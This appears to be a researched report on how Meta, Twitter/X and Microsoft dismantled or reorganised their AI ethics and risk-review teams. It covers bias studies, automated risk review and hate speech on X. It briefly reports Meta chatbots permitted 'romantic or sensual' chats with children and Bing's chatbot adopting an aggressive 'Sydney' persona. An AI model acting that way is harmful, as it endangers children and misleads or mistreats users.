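Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and was auditing the results. The documents showed that it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Both can be true if most changes in these areas are minor. A new button colour in a teenager's account, for example, is probably harmless. But somebody has to notice when a change that looks minor is not, and Meta was giving much of that responsibility to the people who wanted to launch the product.

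Krieger told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments at Meta had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". He had run one of the teams that Meta closed, so he was not neutral, but he accepted that automation could make reviews more efficient. Harbath, the former Facebook policy director, was more favourable to automation. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, provided that people checked its work.

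Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, described the technology more modestly in June 2025. He wrote that the tool flagged legal and policy requirements and played no part in decisions about risk, according to CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees*. This is hard to reconcile with an "instant decision", unless Sherman meant that people had written the rules and the software only matched them to each project. Even then, the match would depend on how the product team had described its project, and an engineer who doesn't see that a feature could help a stalker is unlikely to mention that risk in a questionnaire.

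Job cuts followed on 23 October 2025, as *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) confirms. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told staff in the risk organisation that Meta was replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent, automated process. *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (The Week, 2025) takes its figure from the New York Times. According to CPO Magazine, that figure includes people Meta moved to other jobs.

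AI may not have caused these cuts. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that the published parts of Protti's memo referred to automation, which need not involve AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s. The company might simply have improved a disorderly process and needed fewer people as a result.

According to the same article, the affected teams were probably the ones that helped Meta comply with its 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Meta paid $5 billion and accepted stricter privacy controls, with independent audits every two years until 2039. Responsible Innovation had no comparable legal backing, which may help explain why Meta could close it outright but had to keep some form of privacy review. The settlement evidently did not stop Meta from handing much of the reviewing to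 software. European rules may have been more restrictive, as Meta announced internally that decisions about products and user data in the European Union would stay with its Irish headquarters.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji overstate their case when they argue that AI is unsuited to this work because it can only reproduce patterns from earlier assessments and so cannot identify new risks. A current language model can suggest misuses that appear in no earlier assessment, perhaps including some that a tired reviewer would miss. But they are right to object that a system trained on Meta's past decisions, however good the model, will tend to accept whatever level of risk Meta accepted before.

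An internal Meta policy complicates the case for human review. It allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff approved this obviously bad policy, and so did the company's chief ethicist. Meta changed the rules only after press reports.

### What Meta has measured

By March 2026 automation was official policy. Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, wrote that Meta carried out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and wanted manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". AI usually makes the first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious problems. If experts check most of the results, this is more cautious than the process in the 2025 documents. Protti calls the new system faster and more accurate but gives no error rates,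 which matter at this scale. If Meta automated 90 per cent of 20,000 reviews a year, and one automated review in a hundred missed a serious problem, it would miss 180 serious problems a year.

Meta does publish such figures for computer code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) evaluates RADAR, a system that estimates the risk of each proposed change to Meta's software and approves changes that pass a series of automated checks. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and they caused production incidents (failures in live services) one-fiftieth as often. The comparison favours RADAR because the system selects low-risk changes, which should cause less trouble anyway, but outsiders can at least debate the published figures.

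Product reviews need a different test, since an unfair or manipulative feature may never cause a technical failure. Meta could have experienced reviewers assess a random sample of projects that the AI system had cleared, without seeing its decision. It could do the same with projects that people had cleared, because people also miss problems. Meta's existing audits may already contain much of this information.

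Content moderation, where Meta has also replaced people with AI, shows why an average would not be enough. In November 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relayed complaints that employees had made to the Guardian about AI systems that misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed legitimate posts. Meta replied that its newest systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Both accounts could be true if the systems do very well in English and badly in languages with fewer users. This is only indirect evidence about risk reviews, because moderators judge posts rather than product designs.

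Some privacy rules may not need a reviewer's judgement each time they are applied. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes controls that Meta applies at the point where its software accesses data, so that a privacy requirement still holds as the data moves between systems. For a clear rule, this is probably more reliable than asking an engineer to promise compliance on a form, though somebody still has to decide what the rule should be.

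Meta has been hiring specialists in other kinds of AI risk. In June 2026 three co-founders of Virtue AI, a security start-up, agreed to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI unit, to work on the security of AI agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). They too will work close to the developers. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A question like the one about Facebook Dating's race filter falls outside these categories and would now go to Risk Review, where an AI system would probably look at it first.

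## Twitter: an ethics team removed by a new owner

Meta kept most of its ethics staff when it broke up their teams. Twitter's new owner did not. Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of the company on 27 October 2022, and by 4 November Twitter had dismissed all but one member of its Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team. (The initials spell META, but the team had no connection with Facebook's parent company.)

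Twitter had set up the team in 2021 to audit its algorithms for bias and unintended harm. Rumman Chowdhury, an engineering director, led it. According to Gizmodo, the team sought out well-known researchers who openly criticised large technology firms, when Google's dismissal of Gebru was still recent. The team also published results that embarrassed Twitter. Tangermann reports in *After Saying He Wanted an Open Algorithm* that Ali Alkhatib, who directed a data ethics centre at the University of San Francisco, called the team "one of the only good case studies" of a company ethics group that outsiders found credible.

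### The cropping algorithm

The team's best-known work dealt with the "saliency" algorithm that Twitter used from 2018 to crop pictures in users' timelines. Developers had trained it on records of people's eye movements to predict which part of a picture a person would look at first. It scored every point on a grid, and the software centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 users began posting examples in which the preview kept a white face and cut out a Black one.

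Twitter replied in October, in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, that its own tests had not shown racial or gender bias. The company had run 200 trials for each pair of demographic groups. That gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the tests could easily have missed a modest preference.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter*, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Yee and Tantipongpipat belonged to Chowdhury's team, while Mishra came from a group that improved Twitter's models. They sorted photographs of celebrities into Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they placed a random picture from each group side by side, ran the model on the combined image and noted which person it selected. They did this 10,000 times per pairing, which reduced the margin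 of error to about one percentage point. An unbiased model would have selected each group half the time.

The model chose women over men about 58 per cent of the time and white people over Black people about 54 per cent of the time, according to the company's summary, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The racial gap was larger among women (57 per cent) than among men (52 per cent). The largest gap was between white women and Black men, with the model choosing white women 63.5 per cent of the time. These gaps are smaller than the users' examples suggested, but even a small preference affects many people when software applies it to every picture on a platform. The one-point margin covers only the random choice of pairs. Yee and colleagues had just 213 pictures of white women, so the results for that group may partly reflect how those women were photographed.

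Some of the racial preference seemed to come from what surrounded each face. When the researchers scored each photograph separately before comparing them, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women shrank, while the preference for women over men remained. Many of the photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out, and Yee and colleagues offered this as a possible explanation.

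They were more confident that the design was flawed. Because the software used only the highest score, a tiny difference in score between two faces could decide which one was cropped out, and everyone who posted the same picture got the same crop. They called this "argmax bias", after the mathematical operation that finds the largest value.

The study also found no support for users' complaint that the algorithm cropped pictures of women to show their bodies. In 100 pictures of each sex, the crop missed the head no more than three times, usually because the algorithm had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt.

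Yee and colleagues nevertheless recommended removing the algorithm, arguing that even a perfectly balanced one would take away people's choice about how they appeared. Twitter began testing full-size previews in March 2021 and gave them to everybody in May. Gizmodo credits the team's research with this change, but that gives it slightly too much credit, since Twitter had already promised in October 2020 to rely less on automatic cropping. The study probably had more influence on the company's decision to drop the algorithm instead of trying to fix it.

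That summer the team invited outsiders to look for faults it had missed. Software companies often pay "bug bounties" to people who report security flaws, and Chowdhury and her colleague Jutta Williams adapted the idea to bias. The contest opened on 30 July 2021 and awarded $7,000 in prizes, according to Tech Brew (2021). According to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*, entrants received the cropping model and its code, and the winner of the $3,500 top prize used beauty filters to show which faces the model favoured. These were slim, young, smooth-skinned and stereotypically feminine, with light or warm skin. Other entrants found that the model favoured English over Arabic script and was biased against people with white or grey hair.

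The internal study could not have found most of this because its labels covered only race and sex, so Twitter learned a good deal for its $7,000. Openness was easier because the company had largely stopped using the algorithm it was inviting people to criticise. But Chowdhury presented the results publicly at DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* contrasted this with keeping such findings in a private chat group.

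### Which politicians the timeline favoured

Joan Deitchman, the team's senior engineering manager, also listed "algorithmic amplification" among its subjects. This was more sensitive than cropping, because politicians on both sides suspected that platforms were suppressing them. Twitter could test the suspicion unusually well because, when it introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of its users on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first.

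*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked timeline. The study counted how many users in each group saw posts from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Hardt was a paid consultant to Twitter, and several of his co-authors worked there.

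They measured the extra reach that a party gained from ranking. If 10 per cent of users on the old timeline saw at least one post from a party, and 15 per cent of those on the ranked timeline did, the party's amplification was 50 per cent. A score of zero meant ranking made no difference, and 100 per cent meant it doubled the party's reach.

In six of the seven countries, the main party of the right gained more from ranking than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167 per cent and the Liberals 43 per cent. In Britain, the Conservatives gained 176 per cent and Labour 112 per cent. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. Ranking generally boosted far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about social media.

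When Huszár and colleagues measured politicians one at a time, they found no significant link between a politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified them. Whole parties can still be amplified differently because their politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose that each party has two politicians, that each politician reaches 100 people on the old timeline and 200 on the ranked one, and that nobody on the old timeline sees more than one of them. If the ranked timeline shows both left-wing politicians to the same 200 people, their party reaches no more people than before. If it shows the two right-wing politicians to different people, their party reaches 400, twice as many as before.

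The study does not establish why the right gained more. The algorithm learned from users' behaviour, and parties use Twitter in different ways, so right-wing politicians may have written posts that drew more reactions. The comparison was also imperfect, because people on the old timeline still saw posts shared by users of the ranked one. Huszár and colleagues thought this made their figures too low. For American news sites, the advantage for right-leaning sources was small and depended on which organisation's ratings of political bias the researchers used.

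Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the charge that Twitter's ranking algorithm held conservatives back. They do not settle the separate question of whether Twitter's moderators treated conservatives unfairly when removing posts and accounts.

### From the bid to the dismissals

Musk signed the deal to buy Twitter in April 2022, and staff spent six months waiting to see whether it would go through. The wait also unsettled other parts of the company. The Verge, in an account excerpted by the Social Science Research Council, described a separate research group whose boss had already lost his job during a team outing, and whose troubles reached a crisis when Musk agreed to buy the company.

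Chowdhury's team expected the new owner to close it, so the researchers hurried to publish their work. One former member told Wired that they "knew the runway would shut down when the Elon jumbo jet landed", as Syme recounts in *Twitter's team focused on ethics rushed to publish research papers*. Three weeks before the takeover, the team released a paper on bias in content moderation through an open-access service to avoid waiting for peer review. Several papers on misinformation and algorithms followed. Chowdhury told Wired shortly before the layoffs that the team had orders "in no uncertain terms, not to rock the boat". Tangermann, who relays the remark, does not say who gave the order. It may have come from the old management, which had its own reasons to avoid trouble while the sale was pending.

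Musk dismissed the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, on the day he took over, along with the finance chief, the general counsel and the head of policy, according to Axios' *Nearly every top Twitter exec is gone days after Musk takeover* (2022). Any top executive who might have defended the ethics team was therefore gone before the general layoffs began.

The main layoffs began on the evening of Thursday 3 November, when an email signed only "Twitter" told staff to expect cuts and stay at home the next day. Kristian Lum, a researcher on the team, wrote on 4 November that the company had let go "the entire META team minus one". The last member resigned later that month. Bove dates the team's removal to some days before the main layoffs, but the members' posts fit the later date better.

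Twitter cut its entire human rights team at the same time, according to Shannon Raj Singh, the team's lawyer. The team had worked to protect people at risk in conflicts such as the one in Ethiopia, and had investigated abuse of journalists and activists. Amnesty International USA (2022) doubted that Twitter could meet its responsibilities under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights without such staff. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to the company in protest.

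Dalana Brand, Twitter's chief people and diversity officer, announced that she had resigned on the day Musk took over, as Green, Alba and Ludlow (2022) report in *Twitter Layoffs Seen as Setback to Company's Gains in Staff Diversity*. Some accounts of that week wrongly include her among the people he fired. The layoffs removed the leaders of several groups for staff from under-represented backgrounds, and Agrawal, who had supported those groups, had already gone. By January 2023 the diversity team had shrunk from 30 people to two, according to a former employee cited in Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Layoffs Are Hitting Diversity and Inclusion Jobs Hard* (2023). If that single account is right, the team lost 93 per cent of its members, while the company as a whole lost around two-thirds.

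Twitter executives suggested checking the layoff lists to make sure that the cuts would not fall disproportionately on people of colour, which could have exposed the company to legal claims. The blog post *Inside Elon Musk’s Takeover of Twitter* quotes a press account in which two people said that Musk's team "brushed aside the suggestion". This suggests indifference to the diversity programme, or at least haste, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted to remove particular groups.

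### Money, ideology or neither

Musk gave a financial reason for the cuts, writing that there was no choice "when the company is losing over $4M/day", but Fortune (2022) notes that he gave no details of the losses. At that rate Twitter would have lost about $1.5 billion in a year, so almost any owner who believed the figure would probably have made deep cuts.

Closing the ethics team would have done little to reduce Twitter's losses. Even if the team had 20 members who each cost $400,000 a year, closing it would have saved $8 million a year, equal to two days of losses. But the same is true of almost any small team, and DW lists communications and content curation among the other groups that Twitter gutted. This suggests that Musk mainly kept people he considered necessary to run the site, and that he didn't count a team of internal critics among them.

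Other staff who dealt with harm fared better at first. Yoel Roth, the head of safety and integrity, said that the trust and safety department had lost about 15 per cent of its staff, compared with about 50 per cent across the company, and that front-line moderators were the least affected, according to The Independent's *Elon Musk*. Musk said on 4 November that Twitter's commitment to moderation was "absolutely unchanged", according to Michigan Public's *Twitter layoffs begin, sparking a lawsuit and backlash* (2022).

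The low figure for moderators does not fit well with one popular explanation for the dismissals, that Musk had bought Twitter to end its content moderation policies. Kirsten Martin, a technology ethicist at the University of Notre Dame, told TechPoint that the dismissals were unsurprising for this reason. If that had been his main aim in the first week, moderators would have been a more obvious target than Chowdhury's team, which did not decide which posts to remove. The team studied whether the company's systems made those decisions fairly, and somebody who suspected Twitter of political bias might have been expected to welcome that work. Bove mentions that the team was working on political bias when it closed, and that its former members thought the research could have helped platforms avoid penalising particular viewpoints.

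Chowdhury thought that people like Musk misunderstood the work of ethics teams. She told Wired, in remarks reproduced by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that "there's a lot of ideology and misunderstanding" about these teams, and complained that people mistook scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda". She was well placed to sense the mood in the company, and her remark fits Musk's public comments at the time about "woke" ideas. But she was describing an attitude, and she had just lost her job under Musk. None of these accounts quotes Musk on the team, before or after he closed it.

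Her description of the work as scientific is fair to the cropping and amplification studies. Both used methods that outsiders could examine and reported results that did not suit the team's supposed politics, such as the lack of evidence that the cropping algorithm sexualised women. The choice of subjects did reflect values. Yee and colleagues drew openly on feminist theory and critical race studies to argue that Twitter should drop the cropping algorithm whatever the measurements showed. A hostile reader could have taken that argument as proof of an agenda, but the measurements did not depend on it.

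Musk probably placed very little value on the team, and he or his advisers may also have disliked what they thought it stood for. The evidence for dislike is much weaker than in the case of Gebru's departure from Google, where managers had objected to a particular paper. Twitter dismissed the team before anyone in the new management had apparently asked what it did, so the decision may not have involved much thought about ethics. A team that has to persuade each new owner of its value in the first week is no safer than one whose owner dislikes it. The team also had no legal order supporting its work, like the one the Federal Trade Commission had imposed on Twitter's handling of privacy.

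### Open code and closed teams

In March 2022, about a month before announcing his bid, Musk argued that Twitter's algorithm "needs to be open source", meaning that anyone should be able to read its code. Deitchman described the group Musk dismissed in November as the one "pushing for algorithmic transparency and algorithmic choice". The two positions sound almost identical, and Tangermann thought the dismissals made Musk's promise meaningless.

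In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code for its recommendations. Musk could have believed that volunteers would then audit it for free, and the bias bounty gives that view some support. But publishing the code was not a close substitute for the ethics team's work, because code alone reveals little about a system that learns from data. A reader of the ranking code could see that it predicts which posts a user will react to. To discover that this gave Canada's Conservatives nearly four times the boost that the Liberals received, a researcher needed the control group, records of who saw what, and permission to publish, all of which had to come from the company.

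Outside researchers' access to Twitter was also getting worse. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics warned in November 2022 that the layoffs would hurt independent research, because Twitter had been far more open to academics than Meta, YouTube or TikTok. The warning proved correct. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues lost access to Twitter's data partway through their study, *X under Musk's leadership* (2025), after the company changed its policy.

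Outside researchers have continued to study political amplification with poorer data. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' ranked and chronological feeds from February 2023, and found that ranking increased the visibility of right-leaning accounts more than that of left-leaning or neutral ones. This agrees with the 2020 results, though part of the gap may come from how the accounts behaved. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) used "sock puppets", accounts created to imitate users with known opinions, during the American presidential election. The feed mostly favoured the side an account already leaned towards. Amplified users gained about 37 per cent in left-leaning feeds and 30 per cent in right-leaning ones, compared with the feeds of politically balanced accounts.

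These findings are compatible, because a feed can show all users posts that match their opinions and still give one side a larger total audience. But neither project had a randomised group comparable to Twitter's, and only the company could determine whether its algorithm has become more or less partisan since 2020.

Musk appeared inconsistent again in March 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. Bove pointed out that he had closed an AI ethics team only months before. The letter was mainly about powerful future systems that their makers might fail to control. Someone can sincerely fear those systems and still think auditing photo cropping is a waste of money, and many people in the field have held roughly that view. The dismissals are harder to reconcile with the letter's demand that developers make existing systems more transparent.

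### Hate speech after the takeover

Several researchers tried to measure how Twitter changed under Musk. For *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) compiled a list of 49 hateful words and searched for posts containing them. Because people also use such words to condemn them, the researchers kept only posts that an automated classifier rated as highly toxic, and they removed pornography. They then collected all posts from October and November 2022 by 195 users who had posted such material. Among these users, the average daily proportion of hate speech quadrupled immediately after Musk bought the company. It later fell but still tended to exceed its highest levels from the month before.

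The quadrupling may exaggerate the change. The researchers picked these users because they had posted something hateful during those two months. If hateful posts were more common in November, the sample would include more users whose most hateful period came after the takeover. This selection does not affect the total number of hateful posts, which also rose sharply while the number of ordinary posts stayed about the same.

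The 2025 study by Hickey, Fessler and colleagues covers a longer period, up to June 2023, and is more useful for that reason. The weekly number of hateful posts in English ran about 50 per cent above its earlier level until at least May, while activity on the platform as a whole increased by 8 per cent. The researchers checked 100 of the posts by hand and judged 91 of them clearly harmful. Likes for hateful posts rose by 70 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for ordinary ones. (The paper's abstract describes the rise as a doubling.)

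Musk had claimed in December 2022 that views of hate speech were falling, but he did not publish his method. Musk and the researchers could both be right if Twitter left more hateful posts up but showed them to fewer people. The rise in likes makes this hard to believe, although likes are only a proxy for views, and the researchers had no view counts from before the purchase.

He had also promised to defeat spam bots. The first study found that most types of bot became more common, except "astroturf" bots, which fake popular support for a cause. The second found no reduction in inauthentic activity and possibly an increase. In both studies, some of the apparent rise could have come from human users leaving, which would make bots a larger share of the remaining accounts.

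The timing alone is a reason not to attribute any of this to the loss of Chowdhury's team. The 2025 study found that hate speech began to increase just before Musk completed the purchase, while the whole team was still employed. Users may have been reacting to the news of his takeover.

Within weeks, Twitter also restored Donald Trump's account, stopped enforcing its rules on Covid-19 misinformation and disbanded the outside council that advised it on safety. Contractors who did much of the moderating learned over the weekend of 12 November that they too had lost their jobs (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2022). In January 2023 the company made deeper cuts to trust and safety, including staff who handled hate speech (Wagner, 2023). Any one of these changes is more likely to have increased abuse than the loss of a few researchers who had never removed posts. Hickey and his co-authors state in both their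 studies that they cannot attribute the rise to a particular decision.

The effects of closing an ethics team would probably be harder to see. Twitter's head of trust and safety said after the layoffs that the company would rely more on AI to detect harmful content. The ethics team had been responsible for checking whether such software wrongly hid more posts in some dialects than in others. Outsiders can't easily do this work, because X, as Musk renamed the company in 2023, holds the removed posts, which no longer appear on the public site.

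### X and xAI since 2025

In 2025 Musk merged X with xAI, his artificial intelligence company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the platform. The combined business has since become part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The old ethics team's absence now matters more, because the company builds a powerful general-purpose model as well as an algorithm for ranking posts.

In late 2026 SpaceX's AI group laid off around 60 people, most of the team behind Grok Imagine, its tool for making pictures and video, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. They worked on a product rather than on finding harms, so the layoffs lend some support to the view that Musk is quick to abolish whole teams of every kind, and that Twitter's ethicists were not singled out as much as they felt at the time.

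A pending lawsuit could provide contrary evidence. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (iTech Post, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Allegedly Being Fired*, 2026). Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*, adds that the engineer also complained about the wider risks of AI. If the allegation is accurate, xAI's action was more targeted than Twitter's in 2022, because it dismissed one person over a specific warning, with no general layoff that might explain the decision. The case could also reveal internal messages about why managers dismissed him, which nobody has produced for Chowdhury's team.

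## Microsoft and Twitch: ethics teams cut during the rush to release AI products

Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people to none while Satya Nadella was chief executive. The company's priorities changed as it hurried to put OpenAI's models into its products, but unlike Twitter, it did not have a new owner.

### From 30 people to seven, and then none

The team belonged to Microsoft's AI organisation and included engineers, designers and philosophers. It was largest in 2020. After a reorganisation in October 2022, about seven people remained, according to Platformer. Most of the team had moved to other parts of Microsoft, though some may have left between 2020 and the reorganisation.

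John Montgomery, corporate vice-president of AI, explained the change at a meeting, and Platformer obtained a recording. He said that Nadella and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers fast, and that much of the team would move elsewhere as a result. One employee asked him to reconsider, saying that the team had always worried about Microsoft's effects on society and that the harmful effects were significant. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied, saying the pressures were still the same.

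When staff asked about the team's future, Montgomery told them "it's not that it's going away — it's that it's evolving". He said product teams would do more of the work and the central group less. The seven who stayed found they were too few to carry out their plans. On 6 March 2023 they joined a video call for a "business critical update", and he told them Microsoft was eliminating the team.

He may have meant what he said in October, since Microsoft didn't announce its 10,000 job cuts until January and he could have been unaware of them. The January announcement probably also explains why sources disagree about when the team ended. An article on the website Prasashan and Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns* both put it in January, whereas Neowin's *Microsoft lays off its team responsible for ensuring responsible AI* treats it as a later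 part of the January plan. March is the better date because Platformer gives the day and hour of the call.

Saving money is a poor explanation, since the team accounted for only seven of the 10,000 jobs cut. The recording is better evidence of the motive than a press statement, because Montgomery was talking to the people affected and presumably did not expect outsiders to hear. It is less clear why he thought speed required breaking up the team. He may have thought that ethicists would achieve more inside the product groups if Microsoft was about to release many products at once, or that the company could no longer tolerate people who slowed it down. His answer to the employee slightly favours the second explanation, because he was asked about harm to society and talked about pressure from above.

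Either reading could be true without any hostility to ethics at Microsoft. Members of the team said they generally tried to support product development, but leaders lost interest in long-term thinking once the company was trying to ship AI tools faster than its rivals. Microsoft had put $11 billion into OpenAI by then. About a month after its relaunch, Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new, which must have made the hurry look justified.

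### The Bing Image Creator memo

The team's last big job was to work out what could go wrong when Microsoft released tools built on OpenAI's models. In 2022 the team's researchers wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E to turn written descriptions into pictures. Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries that October, the same month it broke up most of the team.

The researchers had tested prompts with an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography. According to the memo, the results were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The researchers thought this could hurt artists financially and damage Microsoft's brand when the artists complained. They wrote that few artists had probably agreed to the use of their work as training data, and that many did not know software could produce variations on it in seconds. OpenAI had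 also changed its terms to give users "full ownership rights" to the images they made. The researchers considered it "ethically suspect" to tell users they owned an image if the system was in effect reproducing somebody else's work.

Like the race filter that Facebook Dating considered, this problem could easily have passed the usual checks. Copyright generally protects particular works, not an artist's style, so a lawyer might have cleared many of the images.

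The researchers suggested blocking prompts that named living artists. They also proposed a marketplace, so that anyone who searched for an artist's name would see work the artist had for sale. Blocking names would have been fairly easy, although users could have got round the block by misspelling a name or describing the style. The marketplace was much more ambitious, because Microsoft would have had to sign up artists and find a way to pay them.

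Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool without adopting either idea. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had also prompted more work by its responsible AI staff. Both accounts can be true if Microsoft made changes other than the ones the team proposed. The team apparently influenced the product, but outsiders can't tell whether artists were any better off without knowing what Microsoft changed.

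In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes a rival image generator, alleging that it had improperly used more than 12 million images for training. The lawsuit supports the team's prediction that these tools would provoke a fight with the people whose work was used to train them. It is less relevant to the two remedies, which dealt with users' requests rather than training data.

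### Microsoft's defence

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, defended the decision in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), eight weeks after the call. She wrote that closing the team had affected seven people. The company had earlier moved former members into its user research and design teams. It had also invested in the team behind the Azure OpenAI Service, through which business customers use models such as GPT-4.

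Crampton argued that a single team or discipline could never have met the company's objectives. Microsoft had therefore copied its approach to privacy, security and accessibility, with a senior leader in each business group and a large network of trained "champions". This is a reasonable argument for a company of Microsoft's size, as it was for Meta. Even Rumman Chowdhury, whose own team Musk had just dismissed, told reporters for an article that appears on Prasashan that bringing ethics closer to product development could have upsides, if companies such as Microsoft were serious about it. The comparison with security is imperfect, though, because companies that spread security work among their engineers usually keep a strong central security team as well.

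By Crampton's count, nearly 350 people at Microsoft worked on responsible AI in spring 2023, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of a wider job. These were the "hundreds of people" across the company that Microsoft's spokesman referred to. Creatori di Futuro places them all in the Office of Responsible AI, which is probably a misunderstanding.

Microsoft said in its first transparency report that the group grew to over 400 in the second half of 2023. More than half of them worked on responsible AI full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). The full-time staff therefore grew from 129 to more than 200 within a year of the closure, an increase many times larger than the seven jobs lost. Some of the additions were reassigned Microsoft employees, but Crampton had promised to reassign people, and a reassigned employee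 can do the job as well as a new one.

One critic, the American advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024) that the 400 were equivalent to about 300 full-time employees. It compared them with an outside count of 7,133 AI staff at Microsoft in March 2023 and arrived at a share of at most 4 per cent. The calculation is rough, and some of the 400 worked in sales or policy and may not belong in the comparison. Nobody knows what the right percentage would be either. The estimate is still useful because it puts "hundreds of people" in proportion to Microsoft's size.

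Crampton also said, according to Chambers in Technology Record, that Microsoft assembled a group of testers as soon as it received a new model from OpenAI in the summer of 2022. They probed its capabilities and limitations so that the company could plan safeguards. The testing did not prevent an embarrassing launch in February 2023, when users found that Bing's new chatbot would adopt an aggressive persona, "Sydney". Microsoft blamed leading prompts and limited the number of questions people could ask in a row. The remaining seven members of the ethics team still had their jobs at the time, so the March closure can't have caused the failure. But the failure is a reason to doubt that Microsoft's other groups had everything under control.

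### Writing rules and applying them

Former members of Microsoft's ethics and society team complained more about the kind of work the company had lost than about staff numbers. The team had helped designers apply the company rules written by the Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019.

Suppose a rule tells product teams to identify everyone their system might harm and to reduce the harm where they can. The designers of an image generator list the people who will use it and the people who might appear in its pictures. They comply with the rule in good faith but leave out a painter who will never use the product, because none of them thought of her. The office could add artists to the rule, but only after somebody noticed the problem. An adviser who tries an early version with the designers might notice it first.

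Rules also leave decisions open. If Microsoft blocks the names of living artists, a teacher preparing a lesson on one of them loses a useful tool. Somebody has to decide whether that loss matters more than the artist's income, and a policy office can't make that decision for every feature of every product.

*Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023) quotes Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. She had visited Microsoft several years earlier and found that it had embedded ethical principles across the company. She thought this was "probably not long-term stable" without an extra central team. Microsoft still had a central office, so her concern applies only if advice on design needs its own central team. It probably does, as Meta's dispersed ethicists illustrate, but a large enough policy office could do this work.

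The office had some advantages over the ethics team when Microsoft was deciding what to keep. Customers and regulators ask for written rules and records of reviews, but few ask for work like the team's role-playing game. Crampton also reported to Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, while the ethics team sat in the organisation under the most pressure to release products. Microsoft has not said that either advantage affected its decision.

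### The Office of Responsible AI in 2025 and 2026

The office is now at the centre of a much more elaborate system. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), the office decides which new policies the company needs and develops them with researchers, engineers and lawyers. A separate responsible AI engineering team builds tools and writes technical instructions, and Microsoft introduces the policies and tools to engineers together. Each division has a vice-president responsible for its compliance, a lead who runs the process, and champions inside the product groups.

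This partly addresses the former employees' complaint, because Microsoft now has staff whose job is to turn policy into something engineers can use. But general instructions cannot replace a conversation about a specific product. Those conversations fall largely to the champions, who review impact assessments and advise teams developing AI, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*. How well they do this must depend on how much time their managers allow them.

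In 2025 the office also started an Emerging Technologies programme, which Microsoft describes in its 2026 report. It gives teams early advice when their work, such as software that operates a computer for its user, may raise risks that no formal policy covers yet. This is the part of the current system most like what the ethics and society team did when it created rules where none existed.

At least one of the people in charge has the right background. Steph Ballard, Microsoft's director of responsible AI practice, trained in value-sensitive design, which means considering human values from the start of a design. In University of Washington Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026), she talks about the worst things people might do with advanced AI, such as making biological weapons, waging cyber warfare or manipulating what others believe.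 Those dangers are far more serious than imitation paintings, but working on them could leave staff less time to consider the harm to artists.

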